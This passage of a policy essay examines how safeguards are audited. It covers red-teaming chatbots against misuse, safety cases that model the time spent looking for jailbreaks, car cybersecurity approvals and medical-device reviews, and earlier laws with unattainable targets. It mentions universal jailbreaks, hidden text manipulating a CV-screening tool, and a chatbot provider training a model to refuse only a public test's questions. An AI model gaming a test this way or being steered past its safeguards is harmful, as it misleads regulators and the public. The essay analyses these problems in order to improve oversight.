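For premise 3, the red team looks for specific assumptions that could be wrong, such as that the monitoring system detects questions about one stage of making a biological weapon. Premise 4 is doubtful because a real attacker may spend far more time than a tester. Shah and colleagues would compensate by giving the red team full knowledge of the safeguards or loosening them during the test. They would also keep the red team separate from the people who built the safeguards, so the two groups are less likely to share blind spots.

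The argument's weakest step is from these premises to its conclusion. A red team can measure how hard it is to get dangerous help, but Shah and colleagues write that more research is needed to establish how that difficulty relates to overall risk. If getting that help takes seven hours of expert work, that might deter nearly everyone who wants to cause a particular harm, or hardly anyone.

Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, try to fill this gap by estimating how long people would persist. In a simplified example, 100 people a year start trying to make a certain weapon, and anyone who gives up before finishing the necessary work fails. With an unprotected chatbot, the work takes 60 days and gives each person a 10 per cent chance of success. Safeguards add 90 days of looking for jailbreaks. Without any chatbot, the same work takes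 200 days.

| | Days needed | People who persist that long | Expected successes a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected chatbot | 60 | 40 | 4 |
| Chatbot with safeguards | 150 | 5 | 0.5 |
| No chatbot | 200 | 2 | 0.2 |

The protected chatbot adds 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 expected successes a year, compared with 3.8 for the unprotected one. If the developer has set its limit at 0.5, it can release the chatbot with safeguards. But if 20 people, rather than five, would persist for 150 days, the protected chatbot adds 1.8 successes, well over the limit. The red team's result is the same in both cases, so the decision depends on a guess about how patient would-be attackers are. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that the inputs to their model are highly uncertain.

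The example covers only novices with less than $30,000 to spend, so it doesn't apply to a government laboratory. Even for novices, a clean result from FAR.AI would not be enough, because its lower limit of $14,000 is less than half of what some of them could afford.

The developer must also keep testing after release and respond before the risk exceeds its limit. Clymer and colleagues simulate what happens if somebody publishes a universal jailbreak that defeats all the safeguards. In their example, the risk takes three months to pass the limit because attackers still need time. A developer that can repair its safeguards or restrict access within one month therefore stays below the limit.

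*Developing Assurance Cases for Adversarial Robustness and Regulatory Compliance in LLMs* (Momcilovic, Balta and colleagues, 2024) takes a similar approach to the AI Act's duty to protect against attacks. It assumes that some attacks will succeed, so it judges a safety case by how well the provider deals with them and revises its argument afterwards. This fits Article 15, which mentions detecting and responding to attacks as well as preventing them.

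Quick repairs help only when the harm takes time to carry out. If someone could use a single answer to cause a disaster the same afternoon, a developer that needed a month to respond would be too late. Clymer and colleagues leave open how to make a safety case for harms of this kind.

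## How auditors decide that a requirement is met

The developers in these examples judged their own safety cases. Before a car or an insulin pump goes on sale, an outside auditor, such as an official or a testing company, also has to be satisfied. Auditors can examine how the company works, how the product performed in tests, or the argument that the product is safe enough, and the same product can pass one kind of audit and fail another.

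### Cars: documents first, then a sample of tests

Under R155, the approval authority, or the technical service working for it, first checks documents to establish that the carmaker has assessed the risks, managed its suppliers and designed safeguards into the model. It then tests a vehicle to verify that the carmaker has, in UNECE's words, "implemented the cyber security measures they have documented".

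These tests can show that a safeguard exists, but not that the maker has thought of every other way to attack the car. For example, if the file describes signed updates, the technical service can send the car an unsigned one and see whether the car rejects it. The technical service tests only a sample, and under R155 it is to focus on the risks that the risk assessment rates as high. The maker writes that assessment, so if the maker underrates a risk, the technical service is less likely to test the safeguard against it.

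Authorities judge the documents using an interpretation document that governments adopted at the UN. The governments updated it in June 2022 to match the published version of ISO/SAE 21434, according to GlobalAutoRegs. A month later, Italy's transport ministry based its own audit criteria on it, reproducing UNECE's explanations clause by clause.

In the explanations, protecting a vehicle against a risk means mitigating it, which supports reading R155 as a duty of care. Measures under the clause on preventing attacks should "primarily" stop attacks from succeeding, but the maker may deliver some of them after its engineers have analysed an attack.

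Several explanations are meant to prevent box-ticking. An auditor should find the requirement to manage risks unmet if a project's security depends only on completing a risk assessment "without any regard to the outcomes", or if risks stay on a register for long periods while managers put off a decision. A maker should also fail if it picks safeguards from a catalogue without considering what they do for the vehicle, or assumes that its cars are secure because nothing has gone wrong yet. An auditor may not notice these failures, because checking that a risk register exists takes minutes, while finding out whether anyone acted on it may take interviews and old project files.

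Italy's auditors turn these judgements into scores of 2, 1 or 0 for each requirement, and a single zero means failure. To pass, a vehicle needs an average of at least 1.7 and satisfactory results in the physical tests. The vehicle checklist has eight requirements, so the vehicle needs at least 14 of the 16 available points. A maker could score only 1 for detecting and preventing attacks and 1 for its own testing, and still pass if it scored 2 on everything else. In the audit of the management system, a maker that averages at least 1.4 but less than 1.7 has to make corrections and gets one more audit.

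The ministry also gives a team of as few as two people up to three days per model to read the documents, three for the on-site assessment and two for tests. The technical service normally brings in outside experts for the testing and decides which physical tests from the car's development to repeat under its own supervision. Repeating a test can expose a maker that invented its results, but it is much less likely to reveal an attack that the maker never tried. In the brake-update example, somebody would probably have to spot the leftover debug mode in the documents, because two days of testing leave little time for open-ended hacking.

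The international guide for these audits, ISO's *Road vehicles — Guidelines for auditing cybersecurity engineering* (2022), also concentrates on the company. It covers how to audit a cybersecurity management system, what evidence the company should provide and what auditors need to know. It does not cover how to judge the security of a particular vehicle or component, which ISO/SAE 21434 calls a cybersecurity assessment. The second edition, which ISO lists as a draft in the approval phase, also deals with management systems.

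Because countries accept one another's approvals, a carmaker could look for the most lenient authority. To counter this, R155 requires each authority to upload its methods and criteria to a shared database at least 14 days before it grants its first approval, in enough detail for the other authorities to understand the minimum performance it expects. The others then have 14 days to comment. If the authorities can't resolve a disagreement, a UN working party agrees on a common interpretation that they must all follow.

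Governments are still revising these arrangements. GlobalAutoRegs reports that in August 2026 Britain proposed that the interpretation document also state the authority's duty to refuse approval, which is already in R155. A month later, it says, a UN group was reviewing several proposals on how approval authorities should work.

### Medical devices: European processes and American evidence

Notified bodies in the EU publish some of the questions they ask. *Artificial Intelligence in Medical Devices* (2024) is a joint questionnaire from Team-NB and IG-NB, the European and German associations of notified bodies. It places requirements on the manufacturer's processes rather than the product, because the associations believe only control of the whole life cycle can make an AI device safe. The questionnaire is not binding and does not yet take the AI Act into account.

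Eight of its questions concern attacks on AI. Reviewers ask whether the manufacturer has identified risks such as poisoned training data, searched for known attacks, assessed the risks and chosen measures against them. They also ask whether it has hardened its algorithms against adversarial attacks, but not how often a hardened algorithm may still fail. Team-NB and IG-NB describe the underlying weaknesses as inherent in the algorithms and difficult or impossible to fix, which may explain why they don't specify an acceptable failure rate.

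A manufacturer can't satisfy the whole questionnaire with procedures alone. Reviewers ask for quantitative quality criteria based on the state of the art, and for operating limits, such as a maximum dose, with an explanation of how the manufacturer keeps the device within them. A pump maker could answer well by capping automatic corrections, but not by trusting its model to choose sensible doses. Reviewers also ask what could go wrong if doctors used the device on a different group of patients, as in the example of the child's X-ray.

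The notified bodies also do not consider a device certifiable if its model keeps learning while patients use it, unless the manufacturer ensures that the device operates safely within validated limits. Tests done before the sale are weak evidence about a model that has since changed.

The FDA comes closer to auditing the product. When it decides whether a moderate-risk device is equivalent to one already on sale, its reviewers examine what the maker's quality processes have produced, such as designs, threat models and test reports. They do not evaluate whether the maker complies with the FDA's quality-system rules, because the statute does not make compliance a condition of this decision. In the FDA's *Final Guidance* (2023), a webinar on an earlier version of its cybersecurity guidance, the policy analyst Matthew Hazelett told manufacturers that reviewers would check devices against a set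 of security objectives. For example, a device should act only on authentic data, remain available to the patient and accept security updates quickly.

The maker should show that each safeguard exists and that tests confirm it works. The FDA wants makers to try malformed inputs and to check whether an attacker could combine several small flaws into a serious one. If outside testers did the work, the maker should submit their original report. The maker should also explain why it has left any finding unfixed and when users will get any postponed repair. With these details, a reviewer can disagree with the maker about a particular flaw, which would be much harder with only a record that a security review took place.

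FDA reviewers generally don't attack the device themselves, so they still depend on the material they receive. If a pump maker told its testers not to test the radio link, the reviewer would have to notice that the link was missing from the report's description of what the testers covered.

### AI systems that their makers assess themselves

Many high-risk AI systems will reach the market without an outside audit. Annex III of the AI Act lists eight areas of use, and under Article 43 providers assess their own systems in seven of them, including employment, education and law enforcement. In the eighth, biometrics, a provider may assess its own system only if it has fully applied harmonised standards or the Commission's common specifications; otherwise it needs a notified body, which is an outside assessor. AI in products that already require an outside assessment, such as many medical devices,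 goes through that assessment.

The company that sells the CV tool would therefore audit itself. It would check that its quality management system meets the Act, compare its technical documentation with the requirements, and verify that it developed the tool as the documentation describes. National authorities can demand the documentation and order corrections, but they might not look at the tool until employers have used it for years.

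Self-assessment has some advantages. The company knows its tool better than an outside auditor does, and it has to put its claims in writing, so an authority can check them later. But the people who decide whether the evidence is good enough work for the company that wants to sell the tool. They have more room to be lenient if the standards don't define "good enough".

CEN-CENELEC's draft standards leave open much of how auditors decide that a requirement is met. The risk-management draft lets providers set the acceptable level of risk, as long as their criteria are objective. It has separate processes for setting criteria for individual residual risks and for the overall residual risk, and an annex on the objective evidence behind those criteria. The cybersecurity draft is more ambitious because, according to its scope, it provides objective criteria for deciding whether a measure adequately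 achieves its goal.

Suppose the CV company keeps to its limit of one failure in 1,000 test CVs with hidden text, while a competitor accepts one in 20. Both criteria are objective in that anyone can check whether a tool meets them. The competitor could follow the risk-management draft's process, write down its reasons and pass its own assessment, even if hidden text manipulates its tool 50 times as often. An authority could reject those reasons later, especially if it knew what the first company had achieved.

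### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

Carmakers have similar freedom. Under UNECE's interpretation of R155, the residual risk should be within the manufacturer's "stated tolerance of risks". The manufacturer's procedures may also specify when it will accept a justification for exceeding that tolerance. The manufacturer sets its own deadlines for responding to attacks, provided it can justify them. ISO 14971 likewise leaves the criteria for acceptable risk largely to device makers. The FDA, by contrast, decides for itself whether the evidence amounts to reasonable assurance.

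It makes sense to let the maker propose a level, because no single figure would suit both a lorry's brakes and its radio, and a regulator that set one would have to revise it whenever attackers found an easier method. China's 95 per cent threshold for refusals gives chatbot providers no choice of level, but it counts a failure to refuse a request for an insult the same as a failure to refuse a request for a bomb recipe.

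A maker may choose a tolerance its product already meets, in which case the audit shows only that the product meets a limit chosen to fit it. An auditor can guard against this by asking why the maker chose that figure and what competitors achieve. For R155, UNECE expects makers to provide "reasoned arguments and evidence" that their mitigations are sufficient, which gives an authority grounds to challenge a self-serving justification.

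### One road-sign recogniser, three rulings

Suppose a carmaker seeks approval for a car that reads speed-limit signs with a camera and adjusts its speed to match. Its engineers listed altered signs as a risk and trained the software on pictures of them. They also added a digital map, so the car obeys the sign's limit or the map's, whichever is lower. Before testing, they decided that at most 2 per cent of altered signs should be allowed to make the car adopt too high a limit.

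They then tried 25 alterations, such as stickers, tape and paint, 40 times each. On a quarter of the test roads, the map had no limit to compare with the sign.

| | Tests | Camera read too high a limit | Car adopted too high a limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pattern of two stickers | 40 | 36 | 9 |
| The other 24 alterations | 960 | 4 | 1 |
| Total | 1,000 | 40 | 10 |

A process auditor would probably pass the car because the company identified the threat, chose safeguards, set a limit before testing and recorded the results. The same auditor would fail a company that had never considered altered signs, even if its car read them all correctly. A good process auditor would also ask what the engineers did about the two-sticker pattern. If they ignored it because the average was low enough, they came close to completing an assessment without regard to the outcome.

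An auditor of test results would also pass the car, because it adopted too high a speed limit in 1 per cent of the tests and the maker allows 2 per cent. But rewording the maker's limit could change this result without any change to the software. If the limit applied to the camera alone, the rate would be 4 per cent and the car would fail. If it applied to each alteration separately, the car would fail on the two-sticker pattern, where the rate was 9 in 40, or 22.5 per cent.

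An auditor of the safety argument would ask whether the maker has shown that nobody can use altered signs to make the car speed dangerously. The 1 per cent figure supports this claim only if future alterations and roads resemble the mix in the test, but a saboteur can choose both. He would put the two stickers on a sign where the map has no speed limit, perhaps on a new housing estate. The car adopted the wrong limit in nine out of ten tests under those conditions, so this auditor would refuse approval.

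The maker could respond by having the car ask the driver before it speeds up based only on a sign. The camera would still misread 40 of the 1,000 signs, so the change would not help if the test auditor's limit applied to the camera. The third auditor could now approve the car, but would probably want evidence that drivers look at the sign before they confirm, because a driver who always presses "yes" would bring back the original problem.

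The third ruling is the most useful against a deliberate attack, but it demands the most of the auditor. The first auditor can work from a checklist and the second from a number, but the third has to think like a saboteur and know where maps have gaps, and two competent people might disagree about the result. R155 allows all three approaches. Italy requires the cybersecurity experts on its audit teams to have five years' experience at a technical service and at least 40 hours of training in R155 and ISO/SAE 21434, but it does not list machine learning among the minimum qualifications.

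### Who pays the auditor

An audit also depends on the auditor reporting what they find. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Esther Duflo and colleagues, 2013) studied this in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. The state required factories that could pollute heavily to submit an annual environmental audit, and each factory chose and paid its own auditor.

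The researchers ran the two-year experiment with the state's pollution regulator. They randomly assigned 233 of 473 factories to a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. Under the new system, each factory got a randomly chosen auditor, who received a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent technical staff repeated some of the emissions measurements to check the auditors' readings. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

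Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of factories exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, but independent measurements showed that 59 per cent did. Many of the auditors' readings were just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory complied. The factories also reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the worst polluters cut the most.

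Some auditors worked under both systems and reported more truthfully under the new one, which suggests that the incentives mattered more than the auditors' character. However, the researchers changed how factories got auditors, who paid them and who checked their work all at once, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of who pays.

Notified bodies work under a system close to the old Gujarat one, because a device maker chooses one and pays its fees. They may be more reliable than the Gujarat auditors, since they have a reputation to protect and national authorities supervise them and can withdraw their designation. Carmakers in many countries also pay private technical services, but in Italy the technical services are offices of the transport ministry. The ministry's application form for the management-system audit lists payments of €10.20 and €32, which are too small to give the auditors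 much reason to please a carmaker.

The Gujarat reform worked partly because a second team could measure the same smoke. A second team could likewise repeat the 1,000 sign tests and catch an auditor who had misreported them. It would be much harder for that team to check whether a company took its risk assessment seriously. Auditors should therefore look at test results even when those results are a poor guide to what an attacker will do.

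### The PIP breast implants

An audit of processes is weakest when the maker is lying. Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved gel. Its notified body, the German company TÜV Rheinland, assessed its quality system. Between 1998 and 2008, TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times, always by appointment. It never examined PIP's business records or had any implants inspected. French authorities discovered the fraud in 2010, after surgeons had given PIP implants to hundreds of thousands of women around the world.

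Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient, sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000, arguing that it could have discovered the fraud from PIP's delivery notes and invoices. In February 2017 the Court of Justice of the EU ruled that, under the device directive then in force, a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced visits, inspect devices or examine business records. But if it had evidence that a device might not comply, it had to take "all the steps necessary" to fulfil its obligations.

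The court ruled that national law determines when a notified body must compensate patients. Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected Schmitt's claim a few months later, but in 2021 a Paris appeal court found TÜV Rheinland negligent in a case brought by other women.

Under the EU court's test, a notified body has to investigate more thoroughly once it has evidence of a problem, but visits by appointment are unlikely to produce that evidence if the company is hiding it. The EU Medical Device Regulation (MDR) partly addresses this weakness. Notified bodies must now make an unannounced visit at least once every five years and test a sample of the devices or of what is on the production line, which can reveal the wrong silicone even if the paperwork has been falsified.

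An auditor could check software by buying the product in a shop and comparing the version installed on it with the one the maker submitted. This would catch a carmaker that got approval for one sign recogniser and installed a cheaper one, but not a carmaker that was honestly mistaken about how well its recogniser worked. The CV company has no notified body, so its software would be checked this way only if a national authority decided to do so.

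## What earlier laws with unattainable targets produced

According to the third premise of the argument against rules on misuse, a law that demands the impossible leads auditors to accept orderly paperwork as proof of safety. Companies then have little reason to do more than keep their paperwork in order. Several American laws have set targets that nobody could meet at the time, or that sounded absolute, and their results are now decades old.

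### Symbols or inventions

Two theories make opposite predictions about such laws. The first began with the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan, who argued in 1977 that organisations adopt offices and procedures partly because society expects them, and keep these separate from the daily work. A factory might appoint a safety committee because factories are expected to have one, while the foremen run the machines as before.

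Lauren Edelman applied this idea to law in *Legal Environments and Organizational Governance* (1990), a study of personnel practices in 52 organisations. Edelman found that the civil rights laws of the 1960s made arbitrary treatment of employees look illegitimate, and that employers responded with formal procedures, such as grievance hearings, that the laws had not asked for. *Organizations and Law*, from the podcast Talking About Organizations, summarises a later article, which explains that the Civil Rights Act prohibited discrimination without clearly defining it, so employers worked out for themselves what compliance meant. Edelman thought this was easiest when a law was ambiguous, regulated procedures instead of results, and was weakly enforced.

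Edelman's *Working Law* (2016) describes how judges came to treat an employer's policies and complaint procedures as evidence of fair treatment, often without asking whether they worked. In *The Audit Society* (1997), Michael Power, a professor of accounting, described a similar habit among auditors. They tend to check a company's system of controls because the system leaves records and the work is harder to inspect.

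The rival theory is that demanding targets force companies to invent. Lee, Hounshell and Veloso (2007), in *Innovation and Technology Policy*, define technology-forcing rules as those that require performance beyond what current technology can achieve, or the use of unfinished technology. They cite the bans on chlorofluorocarbons in aerosol cans, which led manufacturers to develop new propellants and pumps that were cheaper than the old ones. They also warn that if regulators don't know which technologies might work and what the industry can do, a rule may force companies to develop something that is too expensive or misses the target.

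If the first theory is right, a demanding rule should produce new departments and certificates, courts and auditors should accept them, and the harm should stay about the same. If the second is right, the rule should produce more research, new suppliers and a fall in the harm, perhaps later than the law required. Each theory could be true of different laws, since Edelman wrote about vague ones and technology-forcing rules are usually exact. Under the third premise, impossibility is the cause whether a law is vague or exact, so a law that demanded the impossible in exact terms is a good test of it.

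### A 90 per cent cut in car emissions

On the last day of 1970, Congress amended the Clean Air Act. Cars of the 1975 model year had to emit at least 90 per cent less carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons (mostly unburned fuel) than the 1970 limits allowed, and a similar cut in nitrogen oxides was due a year later. The amendment imposed a flat duty of result, the strictest form of rule. Ford warned Congress that it could not keep making cars after 1 January 1975 with the technology of the day, as quoted in law professor Ann Carlson's *How California's war on smog and its ambitious car pollution rules* (Resilience, 2026).

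Congress had tried a gentler approach in 1965, with a law that tied emission limits to existing technology. Two years later, the health secretary testified that the state of the art had "tended to meander along until some sort of regulation took it by the hand". The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, quoted this testimony in *International Harvester Co. v. Ruckelshaus* (1973), its ruling on the new limits. The court also noted that the government had sued the four largest carmakers in 1969 for conspiring to delay emission controls.

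The 1970 law had one escape clause. The new Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) could postpone the 1975 limits for a year if the companies had tried in good faith, the technology was unavailable and the delay was essential to the public interest. Five manufacturers applied in 1972, and the EPA refused. Of some 500 test cars, only one had met the limits, and none had covered the 50,000 miles over which a car had to comply. The agency therefore predicted how cars would perform:

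emissions at 50,000 miles = emissions at 4,000 miles × deterioration factor

The result depended heavily on the factor used to adjust for a car's aging. Suppose a car emitted 0.3 grams of hydrocarbons per mile after 4,000 miles, when the limit was 0.41. For Ford's cars the EPA used an average factor of 0.8, which implies that emissions fall as a car ages. Multiplying by 0.8 gives 0.24 grams, so the car passes. The National Academy of Sciences used 2.5, which gives 0.75 grams, so the car fails.

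The agency could not easily check what the companies told it. Vinsel notes in *Establishing the State of the Art* that a 1969 legal settlement had forbidden the carmakers to share research on emission controls, which created an "information vacuum".

In February 1973 the court ordered the EPA to reconsider. It agreed that the agency could rely on technology that was still developing, but required it to show that its predictions were reliable. The judges also reasoned that wrongly granting a year's delay would add fairly little pollution, because 1974 cars were already much cleaner than older ones, while wrongly refusing one could do grave damage to the economy.

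The judges also thought the EPA would never use its power to stop Ford, General Motors and Chrysler from selling cars, because about one American job in seven depended on car production. They thought it more likely that the agency would relax the standard late, to a level the slowest company could meet. That would hurt whichever company had invested most, apparently Ford, because its cleaner cars would perform worse than its competitors'. If companies expect the government to back down in this way, doing little is therefore their safest course.

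In April 1973, William Ruckelshaus, the head of the EPA, granted the delay but set interim limits (Senate Committee on Public Works, *Decision of the Administrator of the Environmental Protection Agency Regarding Suspension*, 1973). The strictest applied only in California, which bought about a tenth of new American cars, so the threat was smaller but believable.

| | Hydrocarbons (grams per mile) | Carbon monoxide (grams per mile) |
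|---|---|---|
| Cars without controls | 8.7 | 87 |
| National limit, 1974 | 3.0 | 28 |
| National interim limit, 1975 | 1.5 | 15 |
| California interim limit, 1975 | 0.9 | 9 |
| Original limit for 1975 | 0.41 | 3.4 |

Ruckelshaus judged that most models could meet the national limits with engine changes. Meeting California's limits would require a catalytic converter, which passes the exhaust over a coated surface that turns carbon monoxide and unburned fuel into carbon dioxide and water. Ford and General Motors had already said they could equip their Californian cars with converters. Manufacturers would thus learn to mass-produce converters before they had to fit them nationwide, and the EPA could enforce the limits without shutting down the industry.

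In *Union Electric v. EPA* (1976), the U.S. Supreme Court considered impossibility under another part of the same law. An electricity company in Missouri claimed it could not meet the state's limits on sulphur dioxide. The Court ruled that the EPA could not reject a state's plan for this reason, because Congress had meant to force companies to develop equipment that might seem infeasible. It quoted Senator Edmund Muskie, who managed the bill and had said that people and industries might have to do "what seems to be impossible at the present time". The company could still ask the state for a temporary exemption. The Court left the question of impossibility to other stages of the process, whereas European courts consider whether an order was impossible from the start, as in the case about Italian church taxes.

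The carmakers won more time. In June 1975 the White House's *Press Conference of Frank Zarb* (1975) announced that President Ford wanted to keep the existing limits until 1981. One reason was new evidence, described in a White House fact sheet, that converters produced sulphuric acid. In 1977 Congress postponed the 90 per cent cut until 1980 for hydrocarbons and 1981 for carbon monoxide, according to Lee and colleagues, and relaxed the planned limit on nitrogen oxides from 0.4 to 1.0 grams per mile.

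Even so, carmakers installed the first converters in 1975, and new cars met the amended limits in 1981, according to EPA's *Timeline of Major Accomplishments in Transportation, Air Pollution, and Climate Change*. Most of the 1981 cars had a more advanced converter, controlled by a computer and an oxygen sensor. The law's original deadlines were impossible, but the industry reached two of its three targets within about six years of them. After further rounds of tightening, new cars are roughly 99 per cent cleaner than 1970 models for common pollutants, according to EPA's *Accomplishments and Successes of Reducing Air Pollution from Transportation*.

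Carmakers might have cleaned up their engines without the law, so Lee and colleagues looked for its influence in 2,108 patents on emission controls. Companies applied for more of these in the 1970s and 1990s, when limits were tightening, than in the 1980s, when they were not. The statistical support is weaker than this pattern suggests, because the study found no significant link between patents and the cost of complying with emission rules. The history of the catalytic converter is better evidence. Carlson writes that the engineer Eugene Houdry had invented a rudimentary one by the late 1950s, but carmakers did not work seriously on it until after Congress passed the 1970 law.

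The same companies faced a weaker threat over airbags. In 1970 NHTSA, the road-safety regulator, ordered carmakers to protect front-seat passengers by mid-1973 with automatic devices, which in practice meant airbags. General Motors sold only about 10,000 cars with airbags before giving up, and airbags did not return in large numbers until the late 1980s. The economists David Gerard and Lester Lave attributed the slow adoption to NHTSA's weaker credibility. NHTSA could postpone its own rule, and did, while the EPA needed Congress to approve long delays. Lee and colleagues think this explanation neglects how hard the technology was to develop. They also found that airbag patents rose with the cost of safety rules, so even the weaker threat may have prompted some research.

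### Engines that recognised the test

Companies could also cheat on an exact target by meeting it only under test conditions. In the 1990s the EPA tested diesel lorry engines in a laboratory, at more than a dozen combinations of speed and turning force, and averaged the results. The Regulatory Review's *What Volkswagen Reveals about the Limits of Performance-Based Regulation* (2015) explains that the engines passed, but after some time on the road their computers allegedly changed the fuel mixture to improve performance, which made the engines pollute more.

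Seven manufacturers sold 1.3 million of these engines, which emitted up to three times the permitted nitrogen oxides on motorways, according to the EPA. The EPA's *Mack Trucks Diesel Engine Settlement* puts the 1998 penalty at $83.4 million and total spending to settle the case at more than $1 billion. Coglianese and Nash, in *The Challenges of Performance-Based Regulation*, cite an estimate that the extra pollution equalled that of 65 million cars.

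Volkswagen then did much the same, using software that detected emissions tests and switched on the full controls only during them. The EPA counted about 590,000 such vehicles in the United States from model years 2009 to 2016. On the road, some of them emitted up to 40 times the permitted nitrogen oxides. Coglianese and Nash note that the company avoided discovery for nearly seven years, although the lorry case had shown regulators what to look for.

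These engines are a clear case of compliance that left the harm in place, but the emissions limit wasn't impossible to meet. When researchers at West Virginia University measured diesel cars on the road in 2013, two Volkswagens far exceeded the limit, while a BMW stayed within it on most routes. Volkswagen could cheat because the official test was predictable and took place under conditions unlike ordinary driving, a problem that The Regulatory Review's *On the Pitfalls of Performance Standards* calls "teaching to the test". A chatbot provider could likewise train its model to refuse the questions in a public test and leave close variants unblocked.

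### A ban on any additive that causes cancer

The Delaney Clause has been part of American food law since 1958. It forbids the FDA to treat as safe any additive "found to induce cancer when ingested by man or animal". The clause does not mention a minimum dose, benefits or costs. In 1960 Congress passed a similar clause for colourings.

Companies can obey the clause by leaving the substance out, just as a lockmaker can stop selling a lock that fails a flat rule. But whether a food counted as having "none" of the substance depended on how little the laboratory could detect. In the 1950s chemists could typically detect a few parts per million, and by the 1980s they could often detect a few parts per billion or less. Suppose a wrapper leaves five parts per billion of a cancer-causing chemical in cheese. A laboratory that can detect nothing below 50 parts per billion would find none, but thirty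 years later a laboratory that can detect one part per billion would find a violation in cheese with the same amount.

Congress and the regulators retreated step by step. In 1962 Congress let farmers give animals cancer-causing drugs if an approved test found no residue in the meat. The FDA later proposed to count a test as adequate if any residue it missed would add a lifetime cancer risk of no more than about one in a million. In 1977 the agency moved to ban the sweetener saccharin because it caused bladder tumours in rats, and diabetics and dieters protested. Congress blocked the ban and required a warning label instead. It dropped the label in 2000, after scientists concluded that the tumours arose in a way that did not apply to people.

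The FDA also tried to ignore tiny risks, and the courts stopped it. In the 1980s it wanted to allow two colourings in cosmetics, whose lifetime cancer risks it estimated at one in nine million and one in 19 billion. At the lower risk, if all 240 million Americans had used the colouring, the expected number of cancers would have been about 0.01. But in 1987 the D.C. Circuit ruled in *Public Citizen v. Young* that the clause made no exception for trivial risks.

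In 1992 another appeals court reached the same conclusion about pesticides in processed food. By then the National Research Council had described a "Delaney paradox," in which the clause could keep out a new pesticide with a very small cancer risk while farmers kept using an older, more dangerous one. In 1996 Congress exempted pesticide residues from the clause and instead required a "reasonable certainty" of no harm, a standard similar to the one for medical devices.

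The rest of the clause still applies. In January 2025 the FDA withdrew its approval of Red No. 3 as a food colouring because the dye caused tumours in male rats, although the agency did not think the evidence showed a danger to people. It gave food companies until January 2027 to remove the dye.

The Delaney Clause removed some substances from food, but nobody has shown that it reduced cancer, and such an effect would be very hard to measure. It produced little of the box-ticking that the third premise predicts, because a company either used a listed substance or didn't. Its main side effect was a series of exceptions, some made by Congress and some by an agency looking for ways not to enforce it.

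### Childproof caps that some children can open

The Poison Prevention Packaging Act of 1970 covers the safety caps on medicine bottles, often called "childproof". It requires packages to be "significantly difficult" for children under five to open within a reasonable time, while adults must be able to use them without difficulty. The Act explicitly does not require packaging that no child can open.

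Regulators turned these words into a test. Testers give the package to up to 200 children, aged from three and a half to a little over four, who work in pairs. After five minutes, an adult opens a package in front of any children who have not opened theirs, tells them they may use their teeth, and gives them another five minutes. To pass, the package must keep out at least 85 per cent of the children before the demonstration and at least 80 per cent over the whole test. In a group of 200, it could pass even if 30 children opened it in the first five minutes and ten more did so after the demonstration.

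At least 90 per cent of a panel of adults must also be able to open the package and close it properly. The panel was originally aged 18 to 45. In the 1990s regulators switched to people aged 50 to 70, because older people who struggled with a cap tended to leave it off, which put visiting grandchildren at risk. The test therefore limits both how easily children can open a package and how much adults struggle with it, much as China's test for chatbots limits both harmful answers and needless refusals.

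Child-resistant caps were required on aspirin bottles from 1972 and on most prescription medicines from 1974. Deaths of children under five from medicines and household chemicals fell from 216 in 1972 to 55 in 1989. The 1989 figure comes from *National Poison Prevention Week Child Resistant Packaging Saves Lives* (1993), published by the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), which regulates the caps. The CPSC estimated that the caps had saved about 700 children. According to CPSC's *Child Resistant Packaging Saves Lives*, this estimate allows for the general decline in accidental deaths of children and for changes in how much medicine people used. The Trauma Survivors Network's *Child Resistant Packaging* reports that the caps contributed to a 45 per cent reduction in poisoning deaths among young children from 1974 to 1992.

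The economist Kip Viscusi disagreed in 1984. He found that safety caps had no significant effect on aspirin poisonings and that the rate at which children swallowed painkillers had shifted upward since 1972. He argued that this was because some parents left awkward caps off, while others trusted the caps and stopped hiding bottles, including bottles without safety caps.

Parents would have to become much more careless to cancel the whole benefit of safety caps. Suppose every child who finds an ordinary bottle can open it, but only one in five can open a bottle with a safety cap. Children would then have to find bottles five times as often for as many of them to get at the pills. Carelessness could still have a large effect if parents leave bottles open, because the cap then gives no protection.

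Viscusi studied poisonings, most of which children survive, while the CPSC studied deaths. A cap that slows a child down may reduce the number of pills swallowed without preventing the poisoning. Part of the rise in painkiller poisonings could also be due to the growing popularity of paracetamol, which needed no safety cap until 1980. The fall in deaths is therefore better evidence of the caps' effect, although Viscusi's mechanism is plausible and may have reduced their benefit.

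Children still get hold of medicines despite rules requiring child-resistant packaging. Worst Pills, Best Pills describes a survey of 4,496 people who had called for help after a young child got hold of pills unsupervised. In 34 per cent of the cases the pills were prescription products, nearly all of which must come in such packaging. Because the survey covers only emergencies, it can't show how often the caps succeed, but it does show that some risk remains. That risk includes pills that somebody has moved to a weekly organiser.

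### Opioid pills that are harder to crush

OxyContin is an opioid painkiller designed to release its dose over 12 hours. People who wanted the whole dose at once crushed the pills, then snorted the powder or dissolved and injected it. In August 2010 the drug's maker, Purdue Pharma, replaced the original pills with ones that are hard to crush and turn into a gel in water.

No law had required Purdue to make OxyContin harder to abuse, and the FDA's aim was modest. Its 2015 guidance defines abuse-deterrent properties as those that "meaningfully deter abuse, even if they do not fully prevent abuse". But the agency did reward success. In 2013 it let Purdue describe the new pill's abuse-deterrent properties on the label, and it refused to approve generic copies of the old pill. This case can't show how companies respond to an impossible demand, but it does show what determined users do when one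 product becomes harder to misuse.

The new pill reduced OxyContin abuse, but many users switched to other opioids. Theodore Cicero and colleagues surveyed 2,566 people entering treatment for opioid dependence. The share who named OxyContin as their main drug fell from 35.6 per cent before the change to 12.8 per cent 21 months later, while heroin use nearly doubled. The researchers also interviewed 103 people about the new pill. About a quarter had found a way to defeat its tamper resistance, and two thirds had switched to another opioid, most often heroin.

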